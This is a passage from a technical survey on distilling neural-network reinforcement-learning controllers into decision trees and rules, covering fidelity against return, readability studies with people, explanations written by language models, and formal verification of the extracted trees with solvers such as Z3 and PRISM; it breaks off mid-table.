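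Comparing all the probabilities gives more information than checking the top three. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) makes this comparison for language models trained to imitate a stronger one. One copy matched the stronger model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) in 94.25% of cases, and another in 93.82%. But the second copy's probabilities were closer overall, with a divergence of 0.0147, compared with 0.0172 for the first, where 0 means identical. The same comparison works for a tree whose leaves store the share of each action.

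### Fidelity, return and the path taken

A copy can have a high return despite low fidelity. Garrido-Merchán extracted rules from a deliberately undertrained network for the task with a key and a door, then used a program to edit them, keeping only the edits that raised the return. The final rules matched the network in only about 71% of the states it visits, but had a higher return than the network in all 15 runs.

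Rules can also have high fidelity and still earn a low return. On pole balancing, a list of nine rules matched the network in about 90% of held-out states but scored about 210 points, compared with the network's 490. For landing a spacecraft, Garrido-Merchán fitted rules with finer and finer thresholds to the network's log. Fidelity on the network's states rose, but the rules' average return stayed between −467 and −240, while the network's was 221.

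Qian and colleagues copied networks trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) on two Atari games and the landing task. They compared decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression as copies. Logistic regression scores each action with a weighted sum and picks the action with the highest score. Linear regression computes a single number and rounds it to the nearest action number. The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of the network's.

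| Task | Algorithm | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Spacecraft landing | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Spacecraft landing | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Spacecraft landing | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

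Linear regression fails because action numbers are only labels. If similar states map to action 2 or action 8, the regression may predict 5, which could be an unrelated action.

For the DQN network on the landing task, the tree had higher fidelity than logistic regression (78.0% against 73.0%) but earned less than a quarter as much return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but it would be a mistake for explaining the network, since a copy that earns twice the network's return is not behaving like it.

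The table omits the Atari networks trained with A2C because each took the same action at every step of its recorded games, so even the majority baseline has 100% fidelity.

Expressing the copy's return as a percentage of the network's can exaggerate differences when the network's return is close to zero. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* instead uses a scale on which a random controller scores 0 and the network scores 1. If the random controller's return is −200, the network's is 50 and the copy's is 100, the copy has 200% of the network's return but scores 300/250 = 1.2 on this scale.

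Fidelity and return don't measure whether two controllers follow similar paths. Bratko's first tree did its task well but reversed the force about five times as often as the person it copied. In the power-grid study, the tree completed one episode but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, which can't be seen from the total reward.

Conversely, two controllers can follow the same path with a fidelity of zero. Suppose a game has the actions "left" and "left and fire", and the fire button does nothing. If the network always uses one and the tree always uses the other, their actions never match, but the games are identical. Similar paths don't guarantee similar returns either. In VIPER's corridor, the copy that always goes left takes the same path as the teacher to the exit, but then continues past it and receives no reward.

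To compare paths, one can start both controllers in the same state and record the distance between their states at each later step. If the task or the network involves chance, two runs of the network will also drift apart, so the distance between those runs is the right baseline. Simple measures, such as reversals per minute or the highest load on any line, are often easier to interpret. Al-Tamari and Kadour report return, success rate and agreement in force separately for their pole-balancing tree, but only a plot of the forces showed the shaking.

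### Different trees with the same fidelity

Small changes in the data can produce a very different tree. Two neighbouring proximity sensors detect the same wall, so a test on either may separate the network's actions almost equally well. If a test on the left sensor reduces the impurity by 0.301 and a test on the right by 0.300, removing a few examples can make the right sensor's test the better one. The tree then starts with a different test, and all the tests below it may change.

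Fidelity doesn't show which inputs the network relies on. Two trees that each match the network in 95% of the same test states must match each other in at least 90%, but they can use different inputs and thresholds. Depending on which tree they saw, a reader might conclude that the network relies on the left sensor or on the right.

Bastani and colleagues (2017) measured how much extracted trees vary by extracting ten trees from the same model and counting how many nodes in the same position had exactly the same test. Their method, like TREPAN, queries the model with new inputs for each test. With 2,000 inputs per test, an average of 52% of nodes matched, compared with 22% for an older method that gets few new inputs deep in the tree. With 20,000, the figures were 67% and 25%.

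More queries therefore help, but a third of the tests still varied. The model in this experiment was a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, not a controller. Most of its inputs probably had only two values, such as whether a patient had a certain diagnosis. Exact matches would be rarer with continuous sensor readings, because thresholds of 5.00 and 5.01 count as different.

Other measures are less strict:

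- *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) compares the inputs that two sets of rules use. It divides the number of inputs they share by the number that appear in either. If one tree uses angle and velocity and another uses angle and position, the result is 1/3.
- *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) uses the Rand index, which is the share of pairs of states that the trees group in the same way, either together in one leaf or apart in different leaves. With many leaves, the index is high even for unrelated trees. Two unrelated trees with ten equally full leaves each would score 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

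One way to avoid an unusual tree is to grow several and choose the most typical. The program described by Jacobs and colleagues keeps the tree with the highest average agreement with the others. Suppose trees A and B give the same answer in 96% of cases, A and C in 95%, and B and C in 92%. The averages are 95.5% for A, 94% for B and 93.5% for C, so the program keeps A. This makes an unusual tree less likely, but the program compares only the trees' answers, so the chosen tree may still test an input that most of the others don't.

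Engelhardt and colleagues also grow ten trees at a time, because their oblique trees vary a lot with the random starting point, but they keep the one with the highest return. This is a good way to get a controller, but there is no reason to expect the chosen tree to be typical. Their single rule for pole balancing includes a small negative weight on the cart's velocity, and setting this weight to zero did not change the return. The weight is therefore probably not good evidence of how the network uses velocity.

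To learn about the network, it is better to extract many trees from different samples and trust only the features that most of them share. A test that appears in one tree out of ten is probably due to chance in the sample.

But even a feature that all the copies share may be absent from the network. In the power-grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each controller depends on an input by shuffling that input's values between states. The tree and the forest both depended most on how one element was connected at a substation, while the network depended most on the load on line 11. Shuffling can create impossible combinations when inputs are correlated, so the exact rankings are uncertain. Still, an operator who read the tree would conclude that the network responds mainly to connections, when it seems to respond mainly to line loads.

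## Whether people can read and use the rules

A tree that matches its network in 99% of states is little use to an operator who can't follow it. How hard it is to follow depends on what the operator wants to know. They can explain a single action by reading one path through the tree, but they have to read every path to find out whether the controller ever does something dangerous.

### Following one decision and grasping the whole

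In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "simulatability" to mean a person's ability to work through a model's calculations in a reasonable time. He notes that this can be judged by the number of steps needed for a single answer or by the size of the entire model.

A decision tree can be too large to read as a whole even when each decision is easy to follow. If a tree has 1,024 leaves and every path has ten tests, a person can follow any decision with ten comparisons, but the whole tree has 1,023 tests. Doubling the number of leaves in such a tree adds only one test to each path.

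A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of two units each and two outputs has only 22 weights and constants, which fit on a few lines, but each decision takes 16 multiplications. Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable by nature, and that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

A person can also follow a path without understanding it. Qian and colleagues give a three-test example from each of two trees. For landing a spacecraft, the tree checks that the craft is falling, that it isn't rotating much to one side, and that it is falling faster than 0.1, and then fires the main engine. For Ms. Pac-Man, the tree checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then takes action 7. These features are outputs of a network that processes the screen, and nobody knows what they stand for. The second tree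 lacks what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires every input and calculation to have an intuitive meaning.

### 40,000 controllers written out as code

Testing whether people can read a controller is slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues tried to replace human readers with automatic measurements. They took trained networks for 16 tasks (eight small control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games) and produced about 40,000 copies. The copies were linear formulas, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small networks, in 15 combinations of type and size.

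They then wrote the copies as plain Python code that spells out every test and multiplication, and ran them on the same type of processor. They used the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole controller.

One of their printed examples is a linear controller for the car in a valley. From the car's position x and velocity v, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

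```
push left:   0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575
no push:    -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630
push right: -0.763x +  8.237v + 0.054
```

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the controller pushes right. Anyone with a calculator can check this, but they could work out hundreds of individual actions without noticing the overall strategy. Seeing it takes some algebra. Subtracting the first score from the third shows that, at this position, right scores higher than left unless the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009. The controller therefore mostly pushes the way the car is already moving.

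Writing out the code was essential because large and small copies of the same type got nearly the same measurements when they ran inside standard software libraries. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, reports that oblique trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per action as Python programs and 236 as objects in a standard library.

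The main results of the 2025 study were:

- Copies trained with DAgger earned more than copies trained only on the network's own states. The researchers made this comparison on the control problems and the robots, but not on Atari.
- No type of copy was best everywhere. Small networks earned the most on the control problems, and trees did on Atari. For landing a spacecraft, a small network offered the best balance of return and readability by either measure, while for Pong a tree did.
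- The two measures disagreed about trees and networks. Trees computed their actions faster, but networks with a similar number of parameters could have shorter code.
- Tasks with more inputs needed copies that took longer to run. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of run time among the features of a task that the researchers looked at, and also the best predictor of code size, though by less.
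- None of the copies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 actions.

Readable controllers may still be able to play Seaquest, despite this result. Only about 400 of the 40,000 copies were for Atari games, and the largest trees were small by VIPER's standards. The earlier paper tested eight Atari games, including Seaquest, and found that programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six and came close on the other two. The networks those programs copied may have been weaker, though, and the paper also removed inputs that never change, which cut the number for Seaquest from 172 to 54.

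### What run time and code size leave out

Kohler and colleagues support their measures by comparing them with earlier findings. The run times are consistent with studies with people that found trees easier to understand than equations. The code sizes are consistent with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a deep tree. But these two earlier claims point in opposite directions, so almost any result would have been consistent with one of them. A real test would measure how long people take to read the same controllers and how many mistakes they make.

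The time and space a program takes probably don't match how easily people can read it. A processor multiplies 22.592 by 0.01 about as easily as it compares two numbers, while most people find the comparison much easier. Replacing "s[3]" with "angular_velocity" makes code longer but clearer. A test on an unnamed feature also takes as much time and space as a test on falling speed, so neither measure distinguishes the Ms. Pac-Man tree from the spacecraft tree.

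The measures are more convincing when used to compare controllers of the same type. A tree with 8 leaves is almost certainly easier to read than one with the same inputs and 128 leaves. The measures are much weaker evidence that a tree is easier to read than a formula.

One alternative is to ask people and learn from their answers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a multiple-choice survey. Some questions asked for a formula's output, and others asked how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a range. The second kind is closer to what an engineer wants to know about a controller, because it requires some understanding of the formula, not just calculating one answer.

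### Tests with people

Researchers often describe tree controllers as readable without testing this on people, as *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. A few studies have tested it, but in most of them the tree was itself the controller. Those studies show how well people read trees, but not whether a tree extracted from a network helps people understand the network correctly.

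In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants used three pole-balancing controllers, which were a tree, a list of rules and a small network. With each controller, they worked out the action for each of five states. They finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. The researchers had simplified the network to make the arithmetic manageable. After seeing the full network, the participants said they would have given up on it.

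This confirms that people can follow single decisions in a small tree more easily than in a network. But the analysis covers only ratings and times, not how many answers were right. The task also didn't require anyone to understand the controller's strategy.

The largest study is by Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. Each person watched four clips of eight seconds and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. They then answered the same questions again with a description of the car's controller in one of four formats:

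- a diagram of a decision tree
- text generated from the tree with a template
- an edited version of the text with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

Although all four formats expressed the same logic, people with the tree got an estimated 1.1 more of the four questions right than people with the template text, and 1.3 more than people with the edited text.

Ratings of readability are a poor substitute for a test, because the participants' opinions did not match their results. They rated the edited text as more useful than the tree, although it helped them less. They found the program the hardest format to use, and one person called it "functionally useless". Yet on a score that combined correct answers with confidence, people with the program improved more than people with the edited text.

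The more background participants had in computer science, the better the tree and the program also did compared with text, though only 46 of the 231 participants had any. This is another problem with using run time and code size as measures, because they don't depend on who reads the program. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes a system that adapts its explanations to the reader. Participants guided a self-driving car through a simulated city with the help of explanations in words, as trees or as maps of important features, and the system used two calibration tasks to adjust to each person.

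Two studies did use trees extracted from networks. In the paper on editable programs, 19 machine learning practitioners rated Pong controllers produced by four methods. They judged how easily they could see which inputs mattered, how the controller used them, and whether it chose actions for the right reasons. The extracted program got the highest ratings on all three. Ratings matched performance badly in the driving study, so it would be good to know whether the practitioners could also predict the program's moves.

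Qian and colleagues gave 50 people four states from Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to find the action that the extracted tree would take. The printed questions seem to belong to a different tree. They list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree's first test is on feature 13. The listed values are also mostly in the thousands, while those in the worked example are all below 12.

The other problem is that the researchers cut the printed tree down to three levels so that people could read it, but measured fidelity and return on the full tree. A reader of the small tree therefore can't rely on the published scores. Researchers can easily avoid this by testing the same tree that they show people.

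### Faithful copies that mislead

A readable tree can make people trust a controller more than they should. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this problem for opaque models in general, with medicine and criminal justice as the motivating examples. An explanation can agree closely with a model's outputs and still hide the model's biases. The two researchers developed a method for generating misleading explanations and showed in a study with domain experts that these can lead people to trust a model they shouldn't. Bastani also led the work on VIPER, an extraction method.

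The experiment doesn't involve controllers, but the same risk applies to them because many different trees can match the same network about equally well. A company that wants approval for its controller could extract a hundred trees and show the regulator the most reassuring one, with an accurate fidelity score.

An extracted program can obscure the original rule without anyone intending it. In the paper on editable programs, the researchers extracted a program from a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The expert's rule depends only on the day: apply 27 units of fertiliser after 39 days, 35 after 45 days and 54 after 80 days. The extracted program gives exactly the same doses, so its fidelity is 100%, but its tests compare nitrogen with the number of days since planting, grain weight, growth stage and the plants' total mass.

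The numbers make sense if "nitrogen" means the total amount applied so far. The program first tests whether this total minus the day number is below −17.5. After the first dose the total is 27, so the test becomes true on day 45 (27 − 45 = −18), when the second dose is due. After the second dose the total is 62, so the test becomes true again on day 80 (62 − 80 = −18), when the third is due. Before the first dose the total is zero and the test is true from day 18, but a stricter test with a threshold of −39.5 delays the dose until about day 40. The program therefore uses the amount already applied to track how far the season has progressed, and the plants' mass to tell the second date from the third.

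The expert's calendar rule checks only the date, but a reader who took these tests at face value would conclude that the expert adjusts the dose to the crop's growth. The paper reports that an agricultural expert found the program's most important inputs consistent with agronomic principles. They are, and whoever wrote the calendar may well have had growth stages in mind. But in a cold spring with slow growth, the calendar would give the usual doses at the usual times, and the program might not.

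Short rules are no guarantee either. Dhebar and colleagues misread their own one-line rule for pole balancing, because they overlooked its upper limit.

### Pruning with a check on the return

Ringer and Tokic designed their pruning program to shrink trees that are too large to read. It checks each cut by running the tree again.

Some simplifications don't change the tree's decisions. If two neighbouring leaves have the same action, the test above them makes no difference, and the program replaces all three nodes with one leaf. Tree learners produce such tests quite often, because they may split a node to make one side purer even if the most common action is the same on both sides.

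Other cuts change the tree's behaviour, so the program accepts one only if the return doesn't fall too far below the previous tree's. Suppose the original tree has a return of 200, the user allows each cut to lose 5% of that, and the floor is 60% of it. The first cut must then leave a return of at least 190. If the smaller tree gets 192, the next must get at least 182, and so on down to the floor of 120. If a tree gets a lucky 230, the minimum for the next is still 190.

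A series of acceptable cuts can therefore add up to a large loss, here 40%. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix is looser than the formula in its main text, and would allow the first cut alone to lower the return from 200 to 120.

The program records every accepted cut and the return after it. The finished tree doesn't show which rules the program removed, but an engineer who wonders why it has no rule for a certain situation can use this record to find when the rule was removed and how that changed the return.

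In one of Ringer and Tokic's examples, the program cut a pole-balancing tree from eight leaves to six without reducing its return. Its smallest trees for landing a spacecraft, with about 30 leaves, would fit on a page. But they measure readability by the number of leaves and did not test the trees on people. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure inputs.

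Because this kind of pruning checks only the return, it can remove a network's rare oddities, just as the clean-up effect removes a pilot's slips. Checking fidelity instead after each cut, separately for each action, would keep more of the behaviour a reader needs to see to understand the network.

### Explanations written by a language model

Another approach is to leave the tree as it is and have a language model put the relevant part into words. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses DAgger to fit a tree to the controller, then finds the path that the current state takes through the tree. A language model receives this path, a description of the task and a few sample explanations, and writes a short explanation of the controller's action.

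The main test was a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The engineer can follow a "rescue" strategy, clearing rubble as soon as it finds it, or a "search" strategy, exploring all the rooms first. Both strategies often lead to the same next move, so an observer can't tell them apart from the move alone, but can from the path through the decision tree. If the tests on that path are all about unexplored rooms and none are about the rubble in plain sight, the engineer is probably following "search".

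The researchers checked 20 explanations by GPT-4 of such ambiguous moves by searching agents. When the prompt included the tree path, 18 of the explanations gave the right strategy. None did when the prompt instead included a sample of the agent's past states and actions, or no information about its behaviour. In both of those cases, the explanations were based on the assumption that an agent in a rescue game must be rescuing. Including the tree path also reduced the number of invented facts.

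However, the explanations were less reliable about details. For the same ambiguous moves, only 7 of the 20 explanations based on the path named the right goal, such as the room the agent was heading for.

A study with 29 people tested whether the explanations help. Participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation of its current move, and predicted again. With explanations based on the tree path, their odds of being right were about four times as high as with no explanation, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 80%. The researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by a human expert, although participants preferred the expert's.

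The study also included explanations that used a template to turn the tree path into text. The odds of a correct prediction were 18 times as high with the language model's version as with the template text, but only four times as high as with no explanation. This suggests that people did worse with the template text than with no explanation, though the researchers didn't test that comparison directly.

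These participants saw only the path for the current move, while the drivers in the driving study had the whole tree. A path explains why the agent is going east now, but once the agent has moved, a different path may apply, which the participant has never seen. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the driving study, where a tree helped people more than text did.

Readers were bad at noticing invented facts. Their judgments about whether an explanation contained an error had no significant relation to whether it did. Some said they liked explanations that they knew didn't fit the agent's strategy, because the explanations would have been reasonable for another agent. The study used language models from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones probably invent fewer facts. But if readers still can't spot the remaining errors, the explanations need to be checked against the tree. A program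 could do this for simple facts, such as the position of the rubble.

A bigger difference between this study and its intended use is that the agents followed strategies the researchers had written by hand, which is how they knew the right answers. The agents had an actual strategy called "search", but a trained network may have nothing like it, and a language model would still write a fluent sentence about the network's goal. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation is not guaranteed to describe the controller's actual decision process.

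A language model also can't supply a meaning that the inputs lack. When Qian and colleagues used one to explain the path through their Ms. Pac-Man tree, its explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs.

### Faults that readers have found

The best argument for readable rules would be cases of people finding faults by reading them, but there are few. In an early example, reading Sammut and Michie's satellite rules showed why the controller wasted propellant.

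In the best-known recent case, a Pong controller tracks the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes this fault as previously unknown and credits its discovery to controllers whose reasoning people can inspect. These controllers turn the screen into a list of objects, then compute relations such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers extract a decision tree from that network.

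When the researchers hid the opponent, the network could no longer catch the ball. The usual way of inspecting an image-based network, mapping the most important parts of the screen, had not exposed this problem, because the maps suggested that the network was playing for sensible reasons.

By the researchers' account, they found the fault by reading the readable controllers. This could not show that the image-based network had the same fault, because that network was a separate controller with different inputs. The evidence about the network came from changing the game. Reading the tree was valuable because the researchers learned from it which change to try.

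The later paper on editable programs extracted a short Pong program with six tests, one of which used the opponent's vertical position. This confirmed what the researchers already suspected, but on its own it is weak evidence about the network, because the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball have a correlation of 99.9%.

It was still strong evidence about the program. The researchers replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in that one test. The program then played the normal game as well as before, and it no longer got worse when the opponent stopped moving after returning the ball. Correcting the earlier controllers had required hiding the opponent from them and retraining them.

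The same researchers edited a program for Seaquest. According to the game's manual, players should rescue divers, but the scoring rewards shooting enemies, so the network had learned to leave the divers underwater. The researchers knew this from earlier work, not from the rules. They added one line at the top of the program to make the submarine go up once it has picked up a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

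An edit like this fixes the program but doesn't change the network, so a submarine that the network controls will still leave its divers behind.

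## Proving properties of the extracted rules

An engineer who reads a tree may find a fault in it, but reading can't show that there are no others. For a safety-critical controller, a proof would be better, for instance that a robot never hits a wall from any of its possible starting points. VIPER's small trees were meant mainly to make such proofs possible.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a box of states, and the tree takes the same action everywhere in the box. A claim about infinitely many states therefore turns into a short list of claims about boxes.

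Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the four-leaf tree for pole balancing always pushes right when the pole leans right and is turning further right (angle and angular velocity both above 0). One leaf requires an angle of at most 0 and another requires an angular velocity of at most −5, so neither contains any such states. The other two leaves push right, so the property holds.

Claims about a whole run are harder to prove because the controller can use a different leaf at each step. With 16 leaves and 40 steps, there are 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, conceivable sequences of leaves. Solvers such as Z3 can often handle this many without trying them one by one. Z3 takes a formula that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds numbers that satisfy it or proves that none exist. If it finds that the first three steps of a sequence are impossible, it can rule out every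 sequence that begins with them.

### A proof that the paddle never misses

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they wrote a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the controller moves an 8-unit-long paddle left or right along the bottom, or keeps it still. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. The ball never slows down, and its vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step.

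The proof has to show that the paddle returns every ball that comes down from the upper half of the screen. A returned ball rises to the upper half again at the same speed, so the same result applies to its next descent, and the game never ends. At the lowest speed, a ball needs at most 40 steps to travel down the whole screen and back up. The proof therefore only has to look 40 steps ahead. It works like this:

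1. Divide the states into regions in which the next state is a linear function of the current one. For example, if the ball is in free flight and the tree chooses "right", the ball moves by its velocity and the paddle moves right by a fixed distance. A bounce reverses one of the velocities.
2. Create variables for the state at every step from 0 to 40. Link each state to the next with a rule for every region: if the state is in this region, this function gives the next state.
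3. Require the ball to start in the upper half and move down.
4. Add the opposite of the desired result, which is that the ball never comes back up.
5. Ask Z3 whether any numbers satisfy all these conditions.

If no numbers do, the paddle never misses. If some do, they describe a losing game step by step. (The formula in the paper joins the rules in step 2 with "or" instead of "and". This must be a misprint, because it would let the ball jump anywhere and no proof could succeed.)

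VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, and it played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting position from which it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it.

The researchers used this game to find two ways to fix the problem. The tree was choosing a clearly bad action in one region, so they added a test at the top that picks a safer action there. The other fix was to keep the original tree and lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in less than 5 seconds that the controller never loses.

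### Weaker proofs for the pole

Pole balancing is harder to verify because its equations of motion are not linear. Bastani and colleagues wanted to show that a tree with a single test keeps the pole up while the cart moves right. They replaced the equations with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds, but the proof holds only for this approximation and covers only ten steps, while a test run lasts 200.

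They also tried to prove stability, which means that the pole settles in the upright position from any nearby state. Neither the tree nor the network it was extracted from was stable, even though both had a perfect return. A controller that can only push left or right with a fixed force never lets the pole come to rest.

They therefore fitted another tree, with linear formulas in its leaves, to a controller from classical control theory. They proved that this tree is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at rest and falls along every path from a nearby state. The proof took 3.9 seconds and covers all states in which every reading is within 0.03 of zero, but it again uses an approximation of the equations. This is the strongest guarantee for any of the pole trees, and it applies to a tree that was not copied from a neural network.

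### Small errors in the readings

One can prove some properties without equations of motion. A controller is robust in a given state if small errors in its readings don't change its action. This is easy to check for an axis-aligned tree, where each leaf covers a box of possible readings. One calculates the distance from the current readings to the box of each leaf with a different action. Errors smaller than the shortest of these distances can't change the action.

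Suppose the pole leans right by 1 degree and turns left at 2 degrees per second. The four-leaf tree pushes right. It would push left only if the angle fell by at least 1 degree or the angular velocity by at least 3 degrees per second, so the action stays the same if every reading is off by less than 1.

Bastani and colleagues ran this check on their 769-node tree for Atari Pong in five random states. The check took under 3 seconds per state, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the much larger tree from DAgger. For comparison, they also ran Reluplex, an early solver for neural networks, on a network. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

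The researchers trained that network separately, on the same inputs as the tree, and it was not VIPER's teacher. The comparison is therefore between the effort of checking a tree and that of checking a network the tree was not extracted from.

These times are a poor guide to the speed of today's tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the latest round of an annual contest, in which eight teams ran their solvers on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, with standard file formats and hardware of equal cost. Many modern solvers first compute rough limits on the output of every unit, much as Thrun's validity interval analysis did, and consider separate cases only where those limits are too loose. Checking small changes around a single state is a standard problem for these solvers, so a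 small Pong network would probably take far less time now.

### When a proof about the tree covers the network

Suppose the repaired tree is proved never to lose at toy Pong. The network never loses either if it chooses the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach, because both then go through the same states from the start of the game to the end. If they disagree even once, the network may follow a different path, and the proof no longer guarantees that the network will return the ball. Even perfect fidelity in tests can't rule out such a disagreement.

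A fault in the tree isn't necessarily a fault in the network either. In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues report that the original network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the tree, but that they have no way of knowing whether it has others. One game from the same start is enough to test a counterexample on the network, but not to test whether a proof about the tree also holds for the network.

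How much the disagreements between the tree and the network matter depends on which one controls the system. If the tree does, the network was only a training aid, and the disagreements are irrelevant. The engineer still has to check that the equations describe the real machine and that the inputs are correct. The Atari Pong tree, for example, needs other software to find the ball in the image, and a proof about the tree doesn't cover that software. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the proof doesn't apply to the controller in use.

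An engineer with access to the weights could try to close this gap by combining the two kinds of solver, similar to Thrun's proposal to check a tree's rules against the network. For each leaf, a network solver would test whether the network chooses the leaf's action everywhere in the box. This test will often fail near the edges, where the tree approximates a slanted border with steps. The engineer could then repeat the proof about the whole run while allowing either action in those places. If the proof still succeeds, it covers the network too, but it will probably fail if the strips where the tree and network disagree are wide.

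### A team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026), Farooq and Iqbal used decision trees to check neural networks that remain the controllers. Five simulated drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 by 20 grid. At each step, a drone can send one of 128 messages to nearby drones.

The researchers recorded 100,000 examples from 1,000 runs and used CART to grow a tree for each drone. At a depth of 15 tests, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and matched the network's action in 97.9% of held-out states. Trees given only the drones' 14 raw readings matched it in 78.2%. Derived features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, accounted for the difference.

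Because the grid is finite, Farooq and Iqbal could use PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event by working through every state a system can reach. They checked 18 properties, and 16 met their targets, including all five safety properties. The table shows some of the results, along with estimates from 10,000 simulated runs of the networks.

| Property | Target | Trees, PRISM | Networks, simulation |
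|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Any boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe distance throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The last row is puzzling because a separate property, that the drones capture at least three targets, met its 70% threshold. There are only three targets and every run ends within 200 steps, so capturing at least three seems to be the same event as capturing all of them.

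PRISM's results apply to a simplified model of the drones, so they describe the trees only approximately. Modelling all five drones together would take too many states, so PRISM handles one pair at a time, and the other drones move at random according to statistics from another 1,000 runs. The sum of the ten pairs' collision probabilities is an upper limit for the whole team if the probability for each pair is right. The model also sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one, more often in leaves where the recorded examples disagree. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their bounds are conservative, so the true probabilities could be higher than the calculated ones.

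For a team of seven, the calculated collision probability was 0.41%. The researchers estimate that errors in the statistics could add at most 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total, and write that the result would still be well below the 1% limit. But adding 1.68 points would bring the probability to 2.09%, more than twice the limit.

They also give a formula for transferring a result from the trees to the networks. If a tree disagrees with its network in a fraction ε of states and a run lasts H steps, the probability of an accident is at most H × ε higher with the network than with the tree. Here, H × ε = 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, or 420%, so the formula guarantees nothing, as the researchers acknowledge. To guarantee a collision probability of at most 1%, ε must be at most 0.007/200 = 0.0035%, or about one disagreement in 29,000 states.

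The evidence about the networks therefore comes from simulating them. Farooq and Iqbal present the simulations as confirmation that the safety properties transfer to the networks, but the simulations make the trees largely unnecessary for assessing the networks' safety, because they measure the networks' collision rate directly, without any assumptions about how the other drones behave.

The researchers explain the close match on safety by noting that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares. This is reassuring only if drones are often that close. If they are that close in just 2% of states, disagreements are 3.5 times as common there as on average.

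If a single controller has a manageable number of states, its properties can be checked without a tree. Farooq and Iqbal note that tools such as COOL-MC query the network in the states it can reach and check the resulting model. The result applies to the network itself, and the method needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

### Converting a network into an equivalent tree

Another way to make a proof apply to the network is to convert it into a tree that gives the same output for every input. This requires the network's weights, so it is decompositional extraction. It works for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units have positive sums, the network reduces to a linear formula.

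Suppose a tiny pole-balancing network receives only the pole's angle a and its angular velocity w. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a + w)

h₂ = max(0, a − 4)

The network pushes right if h₁ − 2h₂ − 1 is above 0, and left otherwise. Each unit can be on or off, so there are four cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | Where | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | a + w ≤ 0, a ≤ 4 | −1 | left |
| off | on | a + w ≤ 0, a > 4 | 7 − 2a | left |
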